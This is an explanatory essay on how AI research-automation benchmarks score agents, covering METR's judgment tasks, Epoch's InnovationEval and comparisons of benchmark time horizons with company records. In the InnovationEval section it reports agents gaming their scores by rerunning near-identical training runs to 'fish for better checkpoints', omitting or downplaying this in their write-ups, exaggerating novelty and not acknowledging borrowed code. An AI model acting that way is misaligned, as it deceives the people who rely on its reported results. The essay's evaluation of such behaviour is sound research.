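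A weighted sum doesn't suit some questions. If a research project needs both good code and good decisions, a high score on one cannot make up for failure on the other. A curator who wants to know whether AI could run projects alone should look at the AI's weakest necessary skill, or test whole projects. Epoch also warns that nobody knows exactly which tasks AI would have to automate to set off rapid self-improvement. Some human tasks, such as writing memos, may turn out to be unnecessary if AI systems can share their findings in other ways.

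For most comparisons, curators can publish the score and the number of tasks for each field so readers can apply their own weights. They can also state how much the weights would have to change for the leader to change. In the first example, they could report that A leads if vision has more than 57% of the weight. A laboratory that does mostly reinforcement learning would then know to choose B, even if A tops the leaderboard.

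## Automatically scored tasks and research that needs judgment

Most suites contain few or no judgment tasks, which are tasks whose results need expert assessment. For example, suites rarely test the choice of which experiment to run next, an important part of research, because nobody can score it quickly. A program can time a training script in minutes, but the value of a research direction may not be clear for months.

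Benchmark curators have good reasons to prefer automatic scoring. It costs little to repeat, so they can run each agent many times, and they can score next year's models by exactly the same standard. Expert graders cost far more, disagree with each other, and may expect more from AI next year than they do now.

### Why automatic scores may flatter agents

An agent that can check its own score needs less judgment. Suppose only 5% of an agent's ideas improve a training script, but it can test 40 ideas overnight. It then has an 87% chance of finding at least one that works. A researcher whose ideas work 30% of the time, but who can test only two that night, has a 51% chance. If each idea takes a month to test and there is time for only one, the agent's chance falls to 5% and the researcher's to 30%.

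Automatic scores also suit reinforcement learning, because a program can quickly check which of a model's many attempts succeeded. Newsroom America links recent gains in coding and mathematics to this method, which is harder to use when success is vague or slow to confirm. According to *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, this is the standard explanation for why leading models can rewrite a large program in another language in a week but seem to struggle with original research. This training makes a model better at checkable work, so its scores can be accurate and still be a poor guide to the rest of a researcher's job.

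METR has seen this contrast inside AI companies. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes agents that completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks, in areas where progress is easy to verify, but were much weaker at strategic judgment and at anticipating an adversary. METR (2026) also ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had tested had solved. On a separate, open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. This result comes from only one task, but most suites leave out tasks of this kind.

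Code can also pass an automatic test without being ready to use. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), agents from early 2025 attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. They often wrote working code that the projects could not easily use as it stood, because of poor test coverage, formatting or general quality. Current agents write better code, but a test that checks only whether the code works would still miss these faults.

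It is harder to say exactly which tasks suit AI. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* uses METR's transcripts to test several explanations for why agents are so much better at some tasks than others. It found little or no support for any of them, which its author attributes mostly to weaknesses in the method and data. METR's original suite is also poorly suited to testing whether automatic scoring matters, because a program scores every task in it.

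### METR's judgment tasks

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published results that included judgment tasks relevant to automating AI research. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that METR's employees considered none of the designs useful. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

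These two results explain why some accounts call the designs borderline useful and others say that none was useful. The results are compatible because a design can meet a minimum standard of quality without being one that METR would spend time building. "Borderline useful" confuses meeting that standard with being useful. The best reading is that the strongest models had produced designs of roughly passing quality, but none that METR's staff found useful.

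The strength of this evidence depends on how many designs the staff rated, which Newsroom America does not report. If they rated ten, a model whose designs are useful a quarter of the time would still have about a 6% chance of producing no useful ones. If they rated 50, even a model whose designs are useful only 6% of the time would have about a 5% chance of that result. Newsroom America also gives no human result for this task. If one in ten of a METR researcher's first drafts is useful, ten drafts would include no useful ones 35% of the time. The task therefore shows that the models' designs were not good enough for METR, but not how far the models are behind people.

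In the second task, which does have a human comparison, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR probably used Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a dataset of rated arguments that it had also used in September to test Opus 5.5. Because people's ratings have already been collected, a program can compare a model's ratings with them in seconds, which makes this kind of judgment task easy to repeat. But the task only tests whether a model can recognise good arguments, and researchers also have to produce them.

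Human performance on such a task can mean the performance of one person or of a panel. Suppose ratings are noisy enough that two people's ratings have a correlation of only 0.5. If their errors are independent, one person's ratings have a correlation of 0.71 with the arguments' true quality, and the average of four people's ratings has a correlation of 0.89. A model at 0.80 would beat a typical individual but lose to the panel of four, so a curator could use the same ratings to report that AI is ahead of people or that it is behind.

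Noisy grading also increases the time needed to rank models. Suppose one model's designs score 0.3 points higher on average than another's on a five-point scale, and scores for each model's designs have a standard deviation of one point. For the difference to be twice its standard error, graders would need to score about 89 designs from each model. At an hour per design, that would take 178 hours, or more than four weeks of one person's work.

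Graders who know the problem unusually well can reduce the noise. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* used the researchers behind two papers that were not yet public. They had spent months on the research questions the agents were given, and the agents could not look up their findings. Such graders can spot a superficial answer, but they might also undervalue an approach that differs from their own.

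Newsroom America reports that Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed METR's more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short. Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

### Trying to match a withheld paper

Epoch AI's InnovationEval, published in October 2026, tests judgment by having agents carry out a whole research project. Owen and Bye chose a recent paper that introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. They withheld the paper and asked agents to invent a post-training method. The agents' methods had to beat a strong existing method, and Owen and Bye compared any improvement over it with SDPO's.

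The main test used Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, neither of which had seen the paper. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. Fable 5's method did not improve on the baseline. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous assessment, apparently by copying earlier methods it had access to.

Sol's method also made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar wall-clock times and counted only the part of the method that the task's rules allowed, its share of SDPO's gain fell to 15%. Suppose, for illustration, that in ten hours the baseline reaches 60 points and SDPO reaches 70. A slower method that reaches 63.5 points after 15 hours would seem to achieve 35% of SDPO's gain, but if it had reached only 61.5 points after ten hours, its share at equal time would be 15%.

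Both agents also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs, so that random variation could make a useless method look better. The transcripts show that both recognised this would falsely raise their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention its own reruns at all. Owen and Bye are unsure how much of this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour.

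Rerunning a method and keeping the best result can raise its score considerably. If repeated runs of the same method have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will on average be 1.5 points above the method's true score. If SDPO's real gain were five points, a method with no benefit could seem to achieve 31% of it. Best-of-k is a fair way to find a better solution when the attempts differ in quality, but here the agents were mostly choosing between lucky and unlucky runs of the same method.

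An automatic score alone would have given the agents credit for this luck. Owen and Bye had to review the submissions to find the reruns, and they also found that both write-ups exaggerated how new the methods were. Anyone who used these agents for research would have to do the same checking, which would reduce the time the agents save.

Owen and Bye then tried newer models whose training data probably covered the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by working from a partial reimplementation of SDPO, which it did not acknowledge. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments. Owen and Bye also gave Fable 5 the paper's text. None of these models matched the original result.

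The low scores therefore reflect more than poor ideas, because models that already had the idea also failed. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas remains a bottleneck, and the ResearchGym agent had similar trouble after its curators told it the central ideas of the missing methods. To measure research taste on its own, a curator would need separate tasks for choosing ideas and running experiments.

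All these results come from one research problem. An agent that could match the original researchers on 30% of comparable papers would still fail 70% of the time when tested on just one. Testing more models on SDPO would not help much, since the problem might be unusually hard for all of them. Sol's lead over Fable 5 is also weak evidence about which is the better researcher, because a problem from another part of machine learning could reverse it. Owen and Bye plan to expand the evaluation and repeat it.

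### The case that benchmark tasks are too tidy

Most benchmarks use tasks that are well defined, self-contained and easy to verify, as Lee points out in the newsletter Understanding AI. Critics of METR's chart think this makes its time horizons a poor guide to real work. Witkin supports this argument with METR's own results. METR scored its longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors that make real work harder, then compared how models did on the messier and tidier halves. No model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and Witkin thinks METR should have made this its headline result.

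That figure comes from the original 2025 study, so it is out of date as a measure of what AI can do. It may also partly reflect length, if the messier tasks also took people longer. The comparison is still good evidence that a suite with messier tasks would have produced lower scores. It is much weaker evidence that AI improves more slowly on messy tasks, because *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found similar rates of improvement on the messier and less messy halves.

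Witkin also worries that models have memorised some answers. Most of METR's longer tasks came from HCAST, and about a third of HCAST's tasks had public solutions. He identified 35 groups of related HCAST tasks in METR's suite. Solutions were public for 11 groups, and for another ten only the tasks were public. Memorised answers would raise scores on some tasks and leave others unchanged. METR's later check gives some reassurance, since removing the public tasks made little difference to most models' results, though it made a larger difference to Claude Opus 4.6's.

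One reader replied to Witkin that earlier critics had expected the exponential trend to be limited to software, and that METR's comparison of other fields had probably proved them wrong. This is a fair reply to the claim about software, but it does less to answer the complaint about tidy tasks, because METR's evidence from other fields also came largely from benchmarks with clear measures of success.

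### Benchmark horizons and company records

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark time horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own work. The table shows how many times longer the benchmark or forecast horizon at 80% success was than the horizon in each company's data.

| Source of the longer horizon | Compared with OpenAI's records | Compared with Google's records |
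|---|---|---|
| Estimate for the matching model | 33 times | 41 times |
| *AI 2027*, a forecast scenario | 111 times | 114 times |
| Estimate for the leading models on September 1 | 133 times | 177 times |

The last estimate is 26.7 hours, so the companies' own 80% horizons work out at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google.

All the longer horizons in the table are estimates, not METR measurements. The first and last rows convert a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks, into a METR horizon. The middle row is a forecast. The 33-fold and 41-fold ratios are the most informative because both sides of each ratio concern the same models. Most of the difference between 33 and 133 is because the 133-fold ratio compares a company's records with the leading models instead of the model the company was using.

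METR's November results allow a rough check of the extrapolation. If success falls with task length at the moderate rate used in earlier examples (β = 0.6), the 50% horizon of about 40 hours in those results implies an 80% horizon of about eight hours. That is less than a third of the 26.7-hour estimate but still 40 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. The gap therefore probably doesn't come only from using ECI.

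Much of the difference between METR's and OpenAI's results could come from how they count human time. METR's horizons are based on people who are new to a task, while an estimate of how long an OpenAI researcher would need might assume someone who knows the project. If so, a 40-hour task on METR's scale could take two to eight hours on OpenAI's, since the maintainers of METR's own software were 5 to 18 times as fast as its contractors. The two also judge success differently, as METR's original tasks have a fixed test and OpenAI relies on an AI classifier's judgment.

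Impossible tasks matter even more at an 80% success rate. Some requests in a real workplace cannot succeed, perhaps because a file is missing or the idea behind the request is wrong. Let q be the share of such requests and p the chance of success on the others. Overall success is then (1 − q)p, so an 80% overall rate requires p = 0.8/(1 − q). The next table shows how much impossible requests shorten the 80% horizon when β = 0.6.

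| Impossible requests | Success needed on the others | 80% horizon becomes shorter by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 1 |
| 10% | 89% | 2.2 |
| 15% | 94% | 5 |
| 19% | 99% | 32 |

If 20% or more of requests were impossible, no agent could have an 80% horizon. At 19%, impossible requests alone could account for nearly all of the 33-fold gap with OpenAI. At 15%, they could account for most of it if OpenAI's estimates also assumed people who worked five times as fast as METR's. Nobody has published the share of impossible requests in either company's records, so these are only possibilities. Researchers may also avoid giving agents tasks they expect the agents to fail. This would bias the records in the opposite direction, so success on all of a company's work could be even lower than its records suggest.

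In an addendum, Naam responds to three objections: that ECI may not be the best measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, and that some tasks are impossible. His ratios for *AI 2027* partly answer the first because they don't depend on ECI, although they compare company records with a forecast. Comparing the same OpenAI model on OpenAI's work and on benchmarks answers much of the second, since a lead at Anthropic cannot explain why that model does worse on OpenAI's work. Anthropic's researchers might still get better results from their own models. Naam complains that Anthropic has not published data as detailed as OpenAI's and that it made METR redact the most compelling evidence from a study of the company.

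The objection about impossible tasks is strong against the size of Naam's ratios, but weaker against his finding that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. If the share of impossible requests stayed the same, it would shorten every horizon by the same factor and leave the growth rate unchanged.

### Lower scores and slower progress

Suppose AI's time horizon is 33 times shorter on messy work than on tidy work, and both horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR's latest results suggest for tidy work. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so AI would reach any given horizon on messy work about 18 months later than on tidy work. If the horizon on messy work instead doubled every five months, the ratio between the two horizons would grow about sevenfold over three years. Forecasters therefore need to know the growth rate on messy work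 more than the present gap.

OpenAI's success rates for March and October allow a rough estimate of time horizons. The estimates below use METR's formula and assume that the rates for two-to-four-hour and four-to-eight-hour tasks apply at the midpoint of each range on METR's doubling scale.

| Month in 2026 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
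| Implied doubling time | 5 months | 19 months |

The October estimate of 16 minutes is close to the 12 minutes implied by Naam's ratios, even though it comes from extending the curve far below two hours. With only two points for each month, the doubling times are very uncertain. Still, they show how Naam could find slow progress at 80% success even though the 50% horizon in the same records was growing almost as fast as on METR's tasks. Success improved a great deal on longer tasks but seems to have improved much less on short ones.

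Some of that difference could come from researchers delegating harder work as agents improve, including more requests that nobody could complete. With β = 0.6, raising the share of impossible requests from 10% to 15% would cut the 80% horizon by 55% but the 50% horizon by only 14%. The records would then show little progress in reliability even if agents had become more reliable on the tasks they were already doing, though it may also be that reliability really did grow slowly.

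Judgment tasks provide even less information about the rate of progress. Moving from "clearly below" to "borderline above" METR's bar in a year is an improvement, but a doubling time cannot be calculated from those labels. InnovationEval has no results from earlier years, although Owen and Bye believe recent models score far better than models from a year ago would have. METR thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, despite the model's progress on checkable work.

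METR could measure progress in evaluation design more directly by having the same staff grade a mixed batch of designs from old models, new models and human experts, without knowing the source of each design. The graders could not then raise their standards for newer models, and METR would learn how often an expert's design is good enough to use.
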